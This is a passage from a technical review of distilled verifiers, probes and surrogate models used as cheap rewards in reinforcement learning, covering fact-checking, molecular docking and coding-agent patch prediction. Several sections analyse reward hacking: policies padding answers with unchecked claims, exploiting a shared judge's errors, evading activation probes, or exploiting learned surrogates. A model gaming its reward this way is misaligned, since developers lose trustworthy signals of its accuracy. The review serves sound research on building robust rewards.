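Another way to reduce the number of searches is to run them before training and store the facts they return. *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns these facts into a rubric, a list of points a good answer should contain. Its verifier, Search-Gen-V, compares an answer with the rubric and doesn't need the original pages.

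To build a rubric, a program runs a search on the question and has a large language model use each passage it finds to write new queries. It continues until the searches find no new passages or the new queries repeat old ones. The language model then extracts short factual statements from the passages, removes irrelevant ones, merges duplicates and marks each remaining fact as "vital" or "okay". It also discards passages from the wrong period, such as an article written before the phone in question was released.

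During training, the verifier would read the answer one paragraph at a time and decide whether each fact has full support, partial support or no support in it. The best result in any paragraph counts. The reward is then a weighted average,

R = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where each w is 1 for a vital fact and 0.5 for an okay one, and each v is 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support.

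Suppose the rubric for Lake Baikal has three facts:

| Fact | Weight | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Baikal is the deepest lake in the world. | 1 | 1 |
| Lake Baikal drains through the Angara. | 1 | 0 |
| Lake Baikal lies in southern Siberia. | 0.5 | 1 |

The answer that names the Lena scores 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.6. An answer that leaves out the outlet would also score 0.6, so the false claim is penalized no more than the omission. If the rubric didn't mention the outlet, the answer with the false claim would get a perfect score. Ma and colleagues describe such rubrics as resistant to reward hacking, but the formula rewards coverage and has no penalty for false statements. A policy could raise its score by adding as many claims as possible, true or false, since some may be on the list. Preventing this would require a separate check on precision.

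The verifier is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It learned from the labels and reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, first through fine-tuning and then through reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded agreement with Gemini's labels. On held-out questions, its macro-F1 against those labels was 0.72, compared with 0.58 before training and 0.74 for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Scores were lower on requests for long research reports, at 0.57 for the trained verifier, 0.42 for the same model before training and 0.61 for the larger model.

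For short answers, the distilled verifier was less useful on its own. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it scored 0.77, while checking for an exact match with the reference answer scored 0.82. But exact matching tends to reject correct answers that are worded differently. When Ma and colleagues used the verifier only to recheck the rejected answers, the combined score rose to 0.94. This also saves money, because the model doesn't run when the answers match exactly.

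Building the rubrics takes one to two hours per question. Doing this for the 13,230 prompts in Li and colleagues' training set would take at least 13,000 hours, although a team could process many questions at once. The effort is worthwhile only if the policy answers each question many times. Ma and colleagues had not yet used Search-Gen-V to train a policy, so its value as a reward is still untested.

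### Letting the verifier choose its searches

All these verifiers have to work with the evidence they receive. If the snippets about Lake Baikal don't mention the outlet, VeriFastScore can't retrieve more. Rajendhran and colleagues suggest letting the model detect when its evidence is inadequate and send a better query. If the first results for the Baikal answer dealt only with the Lena, for example, the model could search for "Lake Baikal outflow river".

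Small verifiers for search systems have attracted commercial interest, but there is little evidence yet that they work well. In *You don't need a frontier model. You need a verifier*, a blog post for the AI company AI21 Labs, Freund argues that search agents often find the right answer in one of several attempts and then fail to select it. Majority voting doesn't help when most attempts repeat the same mistake. According to the company, adding Claude Opus as a verifier raised the score of a group of models on FACTS-Search, a Google DeepMind benchmark, from 83.3% to 93.4%.

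Plushcap's *August 2026 Summaries* (2026) reports that AI21 also trained an open 8-billion-parameter verifier, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, because Opus is expensive to run. The rise to 93.4% is a vendor's claim about Opus and doesn't show how much of the benefit an 8-billion-parameter model would keep. Choosing the best of several finished answers is also easier in one respect than providing a reward, because the policy isn't learning to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

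A verifier that runs its own searches could still miss the right page or rely on a wrong one. It would also be slower, because the model has to read the first results before it can write a follow-up query, and every extra search adds a cost that a smaller model can't reduce.

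## How does a distilled verifier work without evidence?

Evidence-free verifiers differ in what they use instead of a search. Li and colleagues at Baidu use a model's memory and a list of facts checked in advance, while Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire use a model's activations.

### Finding out what the base model can state

Li and colleagues call their method the Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning Framework, or KLCF. It isn't meant to teach the policy new facts. It assumes that a base model, meaning a pretrained model before any further training, can already state many facts correctly but mixes them with errors. The reward therefore encourages the policy to state more of the facts that the base model gets right and to leave out the rest. The preparation takes five steps:

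1. The base model answers each question eight times, at a high sampling temperature so that the answers differ.
2. A 14-billion-parameter model extracts the atomic claims from all eight answers.
3. For each claim, a program retrieves ten documents from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then labels the claim as supported, refuted or undecided.
4. A language model removes duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims. The rest become the checklist for that question.
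5. The supported and refuted claims from all questions become training data for the truthfulness reward model.

For the 14-billion-parameter policy, each question produced an average of 38 supported claims, which the fourth step reduced to a checklist of 11. Wikipedia supported 80% of all the claims, refuted 4% and left 17% undecided.

The undecided claims don't enter the checklist or the training data. Unlike VeriScore's "unsupported" label, this doesn't penalise claims that are merely hard to look up. But it also leaves the truthfulness model with few training examples of invented details about obscure subjects, because Wikipedia often has nothing that would refute them.

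Li and colleagues trained the model to answer "True" or "False" given only a claim, and the probability of "True" is the score. Because refuted claims were rare, they first repeated each one three times and dropped most of the supported ones, leaving two supported claims for every refuted one. A third of the training examples were therefore false, compared with about one in 22 of the claims that Wikipedia either supported or refuted, so the scores probably understate how often claims are true. This matters little for GRPO, which only compares answers to the same question.

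### From checklist to reward

During training, another 14-billion-parameter model compares the policy's answer with the checklist. It counts the facts that the answer states (C), contradicts (X) or leaves out (M). Two scores follow from these counts, and a third comes from the truthfulness model:

R_recall = C / (C + X + M)

R_precision = C / (C + X)

R_truth = the average truthfulness score of all claims in the answer

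The main version of KLCF combines them as

R = ¼ R_recall + ¼ R_precision + ½ R_truth

and adds a small bonus for readability, a penalty for answers longer than 850 tokens and a penalty for the wrong format.

Suppose the checklist for Lake Baikal says that the lake is the deepest in the world, lies in southern Siberia and drains through the Angara. Suppose also that the truthfulness model gives each true claim 0.95 and the false claim about the Lena 0.40. Three versions of the answer, all with the first two facts right, would then earn these rewards, leaving aside the bonus and penalties:

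| What the answer says about the outlet | Recall | Precision | Truthfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lake drains through the Lena | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Nothing | 0.67 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| The lake drains through the Angara | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The scores correctly rank an answer with a correct claim above one with no claim, and both above one with an incorrect claim. The rubric reward of Ma and colleagues gave the correct claim and no claim the same score.

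But the Angara is on the checklist only if the base model named it in at least one of its eight answers. Otherwise, the checklist doesn't cover the outlet, and only the truthfulness model can penalise the false claim. If that model also gave the Lena claim 0.95, the answer would score the same as one that left the outlet out.

### How accurate is the truthfulness model?

Li and colleagues tested truthfulness models of three sizes. Each size had its own test set of 3,000 claims, half of them true.

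| Parameters | Before training | With a few examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 72.4% | 78.1% | 81.9% |
| 14 billion | 64.5% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| 32 billion | 77.8% | 82.0% | 83.3% |

*Share of claims judged correctly.*

The models had most of this ability before fine-tuning. With a few examples in the prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 81%. Fine-tuning on well over 200,000 examples added only 2.5 points, and only 1.3 for the largest model. Training on the Wikipedia labels therefore seems to have given the models few facts that carry over to other claims, and mainly to have trained them to report what was already in their weights.

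The labels may help more during reinforcement learning than they do in these tests, because the policy trains on the same questions that produced the labelled claims. If the base model often generates the claim that Lake Baikal drains through the Lena, the truthfulness model was probably trained on several copies of that claim marked "False" and may have memorized the label. It would then act partly as a lookup table for common mistakes on those questions, which would not help on new ones.

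The 14-billion-parameter model also errs more often on false claims than on true ones. Its accuracy of 83.5% and F1 score of 0.842 imply that it accepted about 88% of the true claims and 21% of the false ones. Those error rates are tolerable on a balanced test, but supported claims outnumbered refuted ones by 21 to 1 in the base model's answers. With the same error rates at that ratio, about three quarters of the rejected claims would be true. The reward uses the score itself rather than a yes-or-no verdict, which reduces the effect, but a policy that learns to drop every low-scoring claim will still lose many correct ones.

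### What KLCF achieved

The ablation, in which Li and colleagues trained the policy on parts of the reward, confirms this.

| Reward during training | FActScore | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| FActScore, with retrieval | 54.8% | 0.532 | 0.473 | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
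| Full KLCF | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

*Results for Qwen2.5-14B. Recall and precision come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, with full recall at 32 supported claims. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the answer to the untrained model's on LongFact, another set of questions that call for long answers.*

Using the truthfulness model as the only factual reward made the policy more accurate but less informative. Its FActScore rose from 46.8% to 69.6%, while its recall on LongWiki fell from 0.661 to 0.369, or from about 21 supported claims per answer to 12. The checklist alone kept recall high but didn't improve precision, because the policy could add any claims that didn't contradict the listed facts. GPT-4.1 still preferred these answers 95% of the time, so the win rate probably measures fullness more than accuracy.

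The full reward improved both recall and precision. Li and colleagues appear to have chosen its weights by comparing results on these same benchmarks, which may slightly inflate its scores. But the pattern holds at other model sizes, where KLCF raised FActScore from 36.6% to 55.0% with 7 billion parameters and from 40.0% to 59.3% with 32 billion.

KLCF reaches 61.2%, against 54.8% for training on FActScore itself. This is not clean evidence that the distilled verifier is better than the original, because the two runs differ in what they reward as well as in whether they search during training. FActScore rewards only precision, while KLCF also rewards recall, using a checklist of facts drawn from searches made before training.

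Without the checklist, both rewards target only precision. The distilled reward then has an even larger lead on FActScore, 69.6% to 54.8%, but its policy also loses much more recall. The lead is surprising because the other policy was trained on FActScore itself. One possible reason is that the truthfulness model learned from the same judge and copy of Wikipedia later used to compute the score, whereas the FActScore reward used an outside search service during training.

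A fairer comparison starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, because there Li and colleagues also tried a FActScore reward with a bonus for the number of claims.

| Reward during training | FActScore | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 0.503 | 0.532 | – |
| FActScore | 57.6% | 0.472 | 0.647 | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 0.616 | 0.568 | 70.3% |
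| Full KLCF | 55.7% | 0.663 | 0.597 | 79.3% |

KLCF's lead in FActScore shrinks to 1.8 points once the other reward also encourages more claims. Using FActScore alone as the reward gives the highest FActScore here, as expected. KLCF still beats the combined reward on all four measures, so on this evidence a reward without live searches can at least match one with them. The paper's F1 scores are less reliable. KLCF's F1 on LongWiki is 0.651, higher than the average of its precision and recall, which is impossible if all three are averages over the same answers.

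In one published example, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was asked about the lawyer Amal Clooney and gave the wrong birthday, Oxford college and New York law school. After KLCF training, it got all three right. The new answer was also several times longer, and much of the extra text consisted of statements that are hard to get wrong, such as that she speaks at international conferences.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both made KLCF's training labels and judged the claims in all the factuality tests. If it tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the truthfulness model will have learned the same tendency, the policy will have exploited it, and the result will appear as an improvement in the test scores. Only the win rate uses a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared the answers without looking anything up.

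An independent replication would help, because similar results have been hard to reproduce. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five other methods for training models to be factual, including FactAlign and the VeriScore-based training of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but couldn't fully reproduce the published results of any. When they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method and used common tests, none of the resulting models was significantly better than the original. The evidence source, the judge and the target number of claims each affected the scores more than any method did.

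Some of these replications were limited. Amatya and colleagues, for example, had the resources for only a tenth of the original training when they replicated the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. But they also found that precision fell by 4 to 15 points when they stopped counting claims that were true but irrelevant to the question, which matters directly for a reward that makes answers longer.

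### Training probes to detect errors

The truthfulness model predicts whether a claim is true from the claim alone. Prasad and colleagues instead examine a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer, as the model processes the claim in context. They assume that these activations reflect how uncertain the model is about the claim, even when the text sounds confident.

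For the training data, Gemma-3-12B wrote four detailed answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked every checkable detail, including names, dates, numbers and citations, and looked each one up on the web. It checked everything twice, and a verdict counted only if both checks agreed. This produced nearly five million labels. About 65% of the details were supported, 23% were unsupported and 12% remained unclear.

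Gemma then got a chance to deal with each of its 1.14 million unsupported details. The prompt presented the answer as a student's work and asked Gemma to choose one of three actions:

- maintain the claim, if it was confident that the claim was right;
- correct it, if it knew the right fact;
- retract it, if it was unsure.

For the claim about the Lena, a correction might read "actually, the lake drains through the Angara", and a retraction might read "in fact, I'm not sure which river drains the lake". Gemini, again with web search, graded the results. Only 15% of untrained Gemma's corrections fixed the error, but 69% of its retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

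This took far more labelling than the 176,000 examples in the team's fine-tuning experiment. That figure matches the number of successful interventions, but Gemini graded about 659,000 interventions in total. If each grading call used one search, labelling the details and the interventions would cost nearly $60,000, and the saving over a first training run would fall from ninetyfold to between five- and sixfold.

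The labels train four probes:

| Probe | Input | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Each token of the answer | Whether the token belongs to the same claim as the token before it |
| Classification | The tokens of one claim | Whether the claim is unsupported |
| Correction | The text of a correction | Whether it replaces the error with the right fact |
| Retraction | The text of a retraction | Whether it withdraws the right part of the claim |

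The first two probes find doubtful claims, and the other two supply the reward. The localization probe is a small four-layer transformer. The other three are attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, take a weighted average of the activations and convert that average into probabilities. All four use activations from the 20th of Gemma's 48 layers, and two also use the 30th. On held-out data, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94, meaning it gave a random unsupported claim a higher score than a random supported one 94% of the time.

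### Training the policy to correct itself

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer and the first two probes flag its doubtful claims. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 interventions, and the optimiser compares them with one another. The rewards are

correction: r = P(fixed)

retraction: r = 0.65 × (P(withdrawn) − λ)

where P is the probe's probability, and both P(fixed) and the bracket have limits of 0.1 and 0.95. The number λ starts at zero and rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the attempts. This stops the policy from always taking the easier option. With λ at zero, the best possible retraction earns 0.62, so a correction pays more only if the probe gives it a better than 62% chance of being right.

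The original version of Gemma also judges the form of interventions. An illegible or overlong intervention receives a reward of −0.2. An intervention that is too vague receives 0, as does maintaining the claim.

During training, the probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma that reads the policy's text, so the policy can change what it writes but not the network that the probes measure. Whether this prevents the policy from learning to evade the probes depends more on optimisation than on the probes' design.

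### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the trained policy is 58% less likely to hallucinate, meaning to make claims that Gemini's searches don't support. Goodfire states in its announcement that this figure applies when the policy runs with the probes. In this setup, the probes scan the answer as the policy writes it. When they flag a claim, the policy writes 32 interventions, the reward probes help choose one, and a program inserts it into the answer. The policy then continues writing.

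The paper's detailed results show how the number of unsupported claims per answer falls at each stage:

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy, without interventions | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy, with interventions inserted | 9.6 | 45% |
| After subtracting the errors that the interventions resolve | 7.4 | 58% |

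*Averages over three runs.*

A user who downloads the trained model and runs it without probes therefore gets a 10% reduction. This reduction comes from a change in the policy itself, which is somewhat surprising because training rewarded only the interventions, not the original answers. The policy still makes about 63 claims per answer, so it hasn't simply become more cautious. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about two points of the original model's.

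The largest part, 35 points, comes from how inserted interventions affect the text that follows. Once an answer contains "actually, let me check that", the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of it. Even poor interventions have this effect. Untrained Gemma resolved only about a fifth of its flagged errors, yet inserting its attempts still reduced unsupported claims by 26%.

The last 13 points come from the interventions themselves. An average answer contains 9.6 unsupported claims, of which the probes catch 5.4, or 56%. The policy resolves 3.1 of these, mostly by retracting them, but also spoils 0.9 true claims that the probes flagged by mistake, for a net gain of 2.2. Of the errors that the probes catch, the policy corrects 22%, retracts 36% and mishandles 42%, so it corrects only about one in eight of all unsupported claims.

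It is also possible to work out how much the reinforcement learning contributes, as opposed to the probes that flag errors:

| Model, with interventions inserted | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 31% |
| After supervised fine-tuning on labelled interventions | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt per flagged claim | 57% |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 32 attempts | 58% |

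*The first and third figures are calculated from the paper's detailed results. The fine-tuning result comes from a single run.*

More than half of the headline reduction is thus available without training the policy. Reinforcement learning adds 26 points, much more than fine-tuning on the same labels, and unlike fine-tuning, it also improved the policy's answers without the probes. This is decent evidence that the probe rewards contain a useful training signal. Choosing among 32 attempts adds almost nothing after training.

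Training also made the policy worse at standing by true claims, which the overall figure partly hides. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, untrained Gemma maintained it 38% of the time, but the trained policy almost never did, because maintaining a claim always earns zero reward. For example, if the classification probe flagged the statement that Lake Baikal is the deepest lake in the world, the policy would almost certainly withdraw or "correct" it. The reward probes couldn't have corrected this behavior, because all the interventions they learned from dealt with unsupported claims.

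Such a mistake disrupted the rest of the text in about 3% of answers. In one answer, the policy was explaining *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, when it wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then kept describing the case and retracting what it had just written.

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the probes' training data and also graded the final answers, with largely the same prompts and tools. KLCF likewise used one judge for both. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this and checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they give no error rate. Any systematic mistake that Gemini makes, such as rejecting true claims with few search results, would have been trained into the probes and then raised the policy's test score.

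### What each signal contains

| Signal | Information available at scoring time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KLCF's checklist | About 11 verified facts on the question | Anything the base model never stated correctly |
| KLCF's truthfulness model | What its weights hold about the claim | Claims that its weights get wrong or don't cover |
| Goodfire's classification probe | A model's activations while it processes the answer | Errors that leave no trace of doubt |

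The checklist is closest to real evidence. If it lists the Angara, the verifier can mark the Lena as an error even if every model involved would have accepted it. But it covers only a few facts about each prepared question. The truthfulness model can score any claim on any subject, though only from memory.

A probe may be able to detect a guess without containing the right answer. Suppose Gemma has no firm association between Lake Baikal and any outlet, and wrongly writes "Lena" as a guess. A truthfulness model with the same gap can't look up the answer in its weights, but Gemma's activations may still indicate that the name was a guess. If Gemma has firmly learned that the lake drains through the Lena, its activations may show no uncertainty for the probe to detect. The more often this happens, the less the probe protects against shared errors.

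Some evidence suggests that activations contain more information than a model can put into words. Prasad and colleagues had untrained Gemma write 256 interventions for each flagged error and compared two ways of choosing the best. A single intervention resolved the error 17% of the time. Choosing by Gemma's own ratings, from 1 to 10, raised this to 22%, and choosing by the reward probes raised it to 34%. In an earlier version of the project, training the policy on Gemma's own ratings made it hallucinate more.

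This comparison favours the probes, though, because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's verdicts, while Gemma had only a prompt. Training can narrow such a gap. Fine-tuning improved the 14-billion-parameter version of KLCF's truthfulness model by 19 points, although a few examples in the prompt were enough for most of that gain. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same verdicts to rate interventions in words would better test whether the activations themselves make the difference.

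The classification probe also may not measure doubt. It may partly have learned which kinds of detail Gemma tends to get wrong. If Gemma often invents citations and exact dates, a probe could achieve a high AUC by flagging most of them, whether or not Gemma was uncertain about a particular one. Using that probe as a reward would train the policy against citations in general, including correct ones. Measuring AUC within a single kind of detail, such as dates, would help separate the two explanations.

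## What if the expensive check is a simulation or a program run?

Some checks compute an answer instead of looking one up. A physics simulation can estimate whether a molecule will bind to a protein, and a set of tests can show whether a change to a program works. For years, chemists and engineers have trained fast predictors, called surrogates, to replace slow simulators, so they have more experience with them than developers of fact-checkers do.

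### Choosing which molecules to dock

Drug designers use docking programs to find molecules that might bind to a given protein. The program tests a molecule in many positions in a pocket of the protein and scores the best fit to estimate how strongly the molecule binds. Each score takes seconds, but suppliers now offer billions of made-to-order molecules. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* (Luttens, Cabeza de Vaca and colleagues, 2025) reports that docking 5 million molecules took 10,344 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core), or about seven seconds each. At that speed, docking the study's full library of 3.5 billion would occupy one core for more than 800 years.

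A surrogate can narrow the search. Graff, Shakhnovich and Coley (2020), in *Accelerating High-Throughput Virtual Screening Through Molecular Pool-Based Active Learning*, describe a loop:

1. Dock a small random sample of the library.
2. Train a surrogate to predict the docking scores.
3. Use the surrogate to score every molecule that remains.
4. Dock the most promising ones and add their scores to the training data.
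5. Retrain the surrogate and repeat until the budget runs out.

The simplest way to choose the next batch is to take the molecules with the highest predicted scores. Another rule adds a bonus for uncertainty:

priority = μ + 2σ

Here μ is the predicted score, with the sign flipped so that higher is better, and σ is the surrogate's estimate of the error in μ. Suppose one molecule has a predicted score of 10 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has 9 with an uncertainty of 1.5. The simple rule picks the first molecule. The bonus raises their priorities to 11 and 12, which puts the second molecule ahead because it has a better chance of being exceptional and its result would be more useful for training the surrogate.

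Graff and colleagues tested the loop on 99.5 million molecules that another team had already docked, so they could count how many of the 50,000 best-scoring ones it found.

| Molecules docked | Random choice | Highest predicted score | With uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 300 | 26,000 | – |
| 1.2 million | 600 | 33,600 | 37,800 |
| 2.4 million | 1,200 | 44,000 | 47,400 |

*Number of the 50,000 best molecules found, calculated from the paper's percentages for its most accurate surrogate.*

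The bonus helped here, but with other surrogates and libraries the simple rule often did as well or better. Graff and colleagues suspect the uncertainty estimates were unreliable.

They also tested how much the repetition matters, using about 50,400 dockings on a library of 2.1 million molecules. Docking in six equal batches found 97.7% of the 1,000 best molecules. A random batch of 8,400 followed by one batch of 42,000 chosen by the surrogate found 94.9%, so most of the benefit came from the first round of training. With 42,000 random dockings and only 8,400 chosen ones, the share fell to 77.4%. Once the surrogate is reasonably accurate, the dockings it chooses are much more likely to find top molecules than random ones.

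Luttens and colleagues used only one round. They docked a million random molecules, marked the top 1% as "active" and trained a classifier to recognise them. They held back a fifth of the dockings to measure how closely a new molecule resembles the known active ones (P₁) and inactive ones (P₀). They then docked the 5 million molecules with the largest P₁ − P₀. For one target, a dopamine receptor, 49% of these scored above the threshold for the top 1%. The whole procedure needed 568 times less computing than docking the entire library.

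In laboratory tests, only two of 31 top-ranked molecules bound to the receptor. Luttens and colleagues note that screens of smaller libraries had similar success rates. They suggest that docking accuracy may now be the limit, since in a very large library more molecules can reach the top of the list through scoring errors.

In these searches, the team uses the surrogate only to choose which molecules to dock. If it overrates a molecule, docking corrects the mistake a few seconds later. If it underrates one, the team misses a candidate. The surrogate's score never counts as a result, but in reinforcement learning it would, because the policy receives that score as its reward.

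### Training a language model on docking scores

A chemical language model writes molecules as strings of characters, such as "CCO" for ethanol. It can serve as a policy, with the docking score as its reward. One option is to run the docking program during training but limit the number of calls. *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (Korkmaz, Izdebski and colleagues, 2026) compares methods, with each limited to 3,000 docking calls per protein. To count as a hit, a molecule must dock well and meet limits on drug-likeness and ease of synthesis.

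| Method | PARP1 | FA7 | 5HT1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules from an existing library | 4.0% | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| REINVENT | 4.7% | 2.0% | 26.0% |
| Augmented Memory | 17.0% | 2.6% | 52.0% |
| GEAM | 45.2% | 20.6% | 47.7% |
| Saturn | 58.0% | 14.5% | 68.2% |

*Share of hits for three of the five proteins tested.*

REINVENT, a standard method for training chemical language models with reinforcement learning, barely improves on the existing library. Good molecules are rare, so most of its 3,000 simulator calls return low scores, from which it learns little. Augmented Memory and Saturn also use reinforcement learning but learn more from each call, partly by reusing earlier results. If the ratio covers all 3,000 molecules, REINVENT finds about 140 hits for PARP1 and Saturn about 1,740, though Saturn's results varied widely between runs. A better training method can therefore save as many simulator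 calls as a surrogate might. Korkmaz and colleagues report still better results from a single model that both generates molecules and predicts their scores.

*A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) also trains directly on docking, with 3,000 calls for each of five proteins. It keeps the best molecules in a buffer and trains on them again, so one docking result can contribute to several updates. At seven seconds per molecule, 3,000 dockings take about six core-hours. Docking programs differ in speed, but a run of this size hardly needs a surrogate.

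In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Generating Covalent Inhibitor Candidates*, Gil (2026) needed a learned surrogate for the docking program AutoDock Vina because the training method scores tens of thousands of molecules per iteration. Gil trained a separate surrogate for each of two proteins. The surrogates explained 86% and 75% of the variation in docking scores, with average errors of 0.54 and 0.74 kcal/mol. The reward combined the predicted docking score with other scores, including learned estimates of whether the molecule would form a permanent bond with the protein.

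These accuracies were measured on molecules from the database that supplied the training data, but the policy generates new ones. With the basic set of scores for the second protein, acetylcholinesterase, 9,053 of the policy's 10,000 molecules met every threshold. Most contained boron, and only six were known inhibitors. The policy may have found a useful family of molecules or one whose learned scores are too high, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Gil ran the real docking program on the 250 molecules with the best predicted docking scores from each model, but only after training, so the results could not affect the reward.

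A surrogate's accuracy on a fixed library is a poor guide to its accuracy as a reward. The error rates that Luttens and colleagues guarantee apply only when new molecules come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and training keeps changing the distribution of molecules a policy generates. In *Understanding active learning of molecular docking and its applications*, Kim, Nam and Ryu (2024) found that surrogate rankings agreed with docking rankings mainly among high-scoring molecules. That suits a search for the best candidates, but early in training a policy generates mostly mediocre molecules, and the reward has to rank those as well.

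One remedy is to train the surrogate on what the policy actually produces. *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for simulators in general, collecting training data from agents' own runs. This makes the surrogate accurate in the situations that agents usually reach, but less accurate elsewhere. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models* (2026), a policy first trains on the real simulator, and its runs then train a surrogate. Developers can use that surrogate to retrain the policy when they later change the reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats exploitation of a learned simulator and exploitation of a learned reward model as the same mathematical problem.

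### Predicting whether a patch will pass its tests

Software offers more controlled evidence about how to build a substitute for the check. A coding agent is a language model that receives a code repository and a bug description, reads and edits files, runs commands, and submits a patch. A program then checks the patch by running tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Each attempt needs a working copy of the software, and someone must have already written suitable tests.

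Suppose a date parser crashes on 29 February. A test might run it on "29 February 2024" and compare the result with the right date. The test only passes or fails, so it can't rank two patches that both fail, even if one is nearly right. If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model to predict the test result without running the tests. Most of the team works on Alibaba's Qwen models, and the verifier is a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. It reads the agent's whole trajectory, meaning its reasoning, its commands and their output, followed by the patch. The prompt asks whether the agent solved the problem, and the model answers YES or NO. The score is

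s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.72 and NO a probability of 0.18, the score is 0.80.

This verifier falls between evidence-reading and evidence-free because its input includes the output of any tests the agent chose to run, but not the results of the tests that decide whether the patch is right. If the agent tried only "28 February 2024", the trajectory contains a successful run that doesn't show whether the bug is fixed.

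To create the labels, Shum and colleagues ran three models, two from Qwen and one from Anthropic, on problems from four public collections. They ran the tests on more than 400,000 trajectories and kept about 100,000 usable examples. They also dropped every problem that no attempt solved, since its tests were probably too strict or its description too vague. This should make the labels cleaner, but it also removes problems that were just too hard.

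### Why equally good selectors can be unequal rewards

Developers usually evaluate such verifiers by selection. An agent attempts each problem several times, the verifier picks the attempt with the highest score, and the result is the share of problems for which that attempt is right. Shum and colleagues found that this can be a misleading guide to a verifier's value in training. They compared two early versions, A and B:

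| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement from selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.095 higher than B's | – |
| Calibration error | about a third of B's | – |
| Policy trained on its scores | improved steadily | became unstable, then collapsed |

Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but reinforcement learning uses every attempt's score, so the ranking of the others matters too. AUC measures ranking quality as the chance that a random correct attempt scores above a random incorrect one. Verifier B often gave correct attempts low scores and incorrect ones high scores. When an incorrect attempt outscores a correct one, training favours the incorrect one.

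Calibration concerns the size of the scores. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the attempts that it scores at 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the attempts into groups by score and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of attempts in the group) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose a verifier scores half of all attempts at 0.9 and the other half at 0.2. If 60% of the first half and 20% of the second are correct, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15.

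Shum and colleagues need a further assumption to prove their claim that a calibrated verifier gives an unbiased training signal. For example, if an agent solves 67% of its problems and a verifier gives every attempt 0.67, the verifier is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and the policy learns nothing from its scores.

Some calibration errors are also harmless. The algorithm used in the study computes advantages as GRPO does, so scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 have the same effect as scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. A verifier that is too pessimistic by the same amount everywhere has a high ECE but trains the policy equally well. Uneven errors, such as too much confidence in one kind of wrong patch, do harm training.

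The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because the two verifiers differed in several other ways. Both were trained on 20,000 examples, but A's examples had two correct attempts for every incorrect one and came from several models and collections. B's had one correct attempt for every four incorrect ones and came only from Anthropic's Claude and a single collection. The policy was a Qwen model, so B had to score an agent unlike the one it was trained on, which might itself explain part of the collapse.

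Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over 16,000 attempts at 500 problems, so a verifier could do well partly by recognising which problems are easy. As with VeriFastScore, only comparisons within a problem matter for training, so it would be better to calculate AUC within each problem and then average the results.

### How many labels, and which ones?

Shum and colleagues varied the number of training examples and measured how well the verifier chose among up to 32 attempts. With fewer than 5,000 examples, its choices could get worse as the number of attempts grew. This happens because the attempt with the highest score is selected, so one badly overrated attempt is enough to spoil the choice. If each wrong attempt has a 1% chance of mistakenly getting a top score, the chance that at least one does is 4% among four wrong attempts and 28% among 32.

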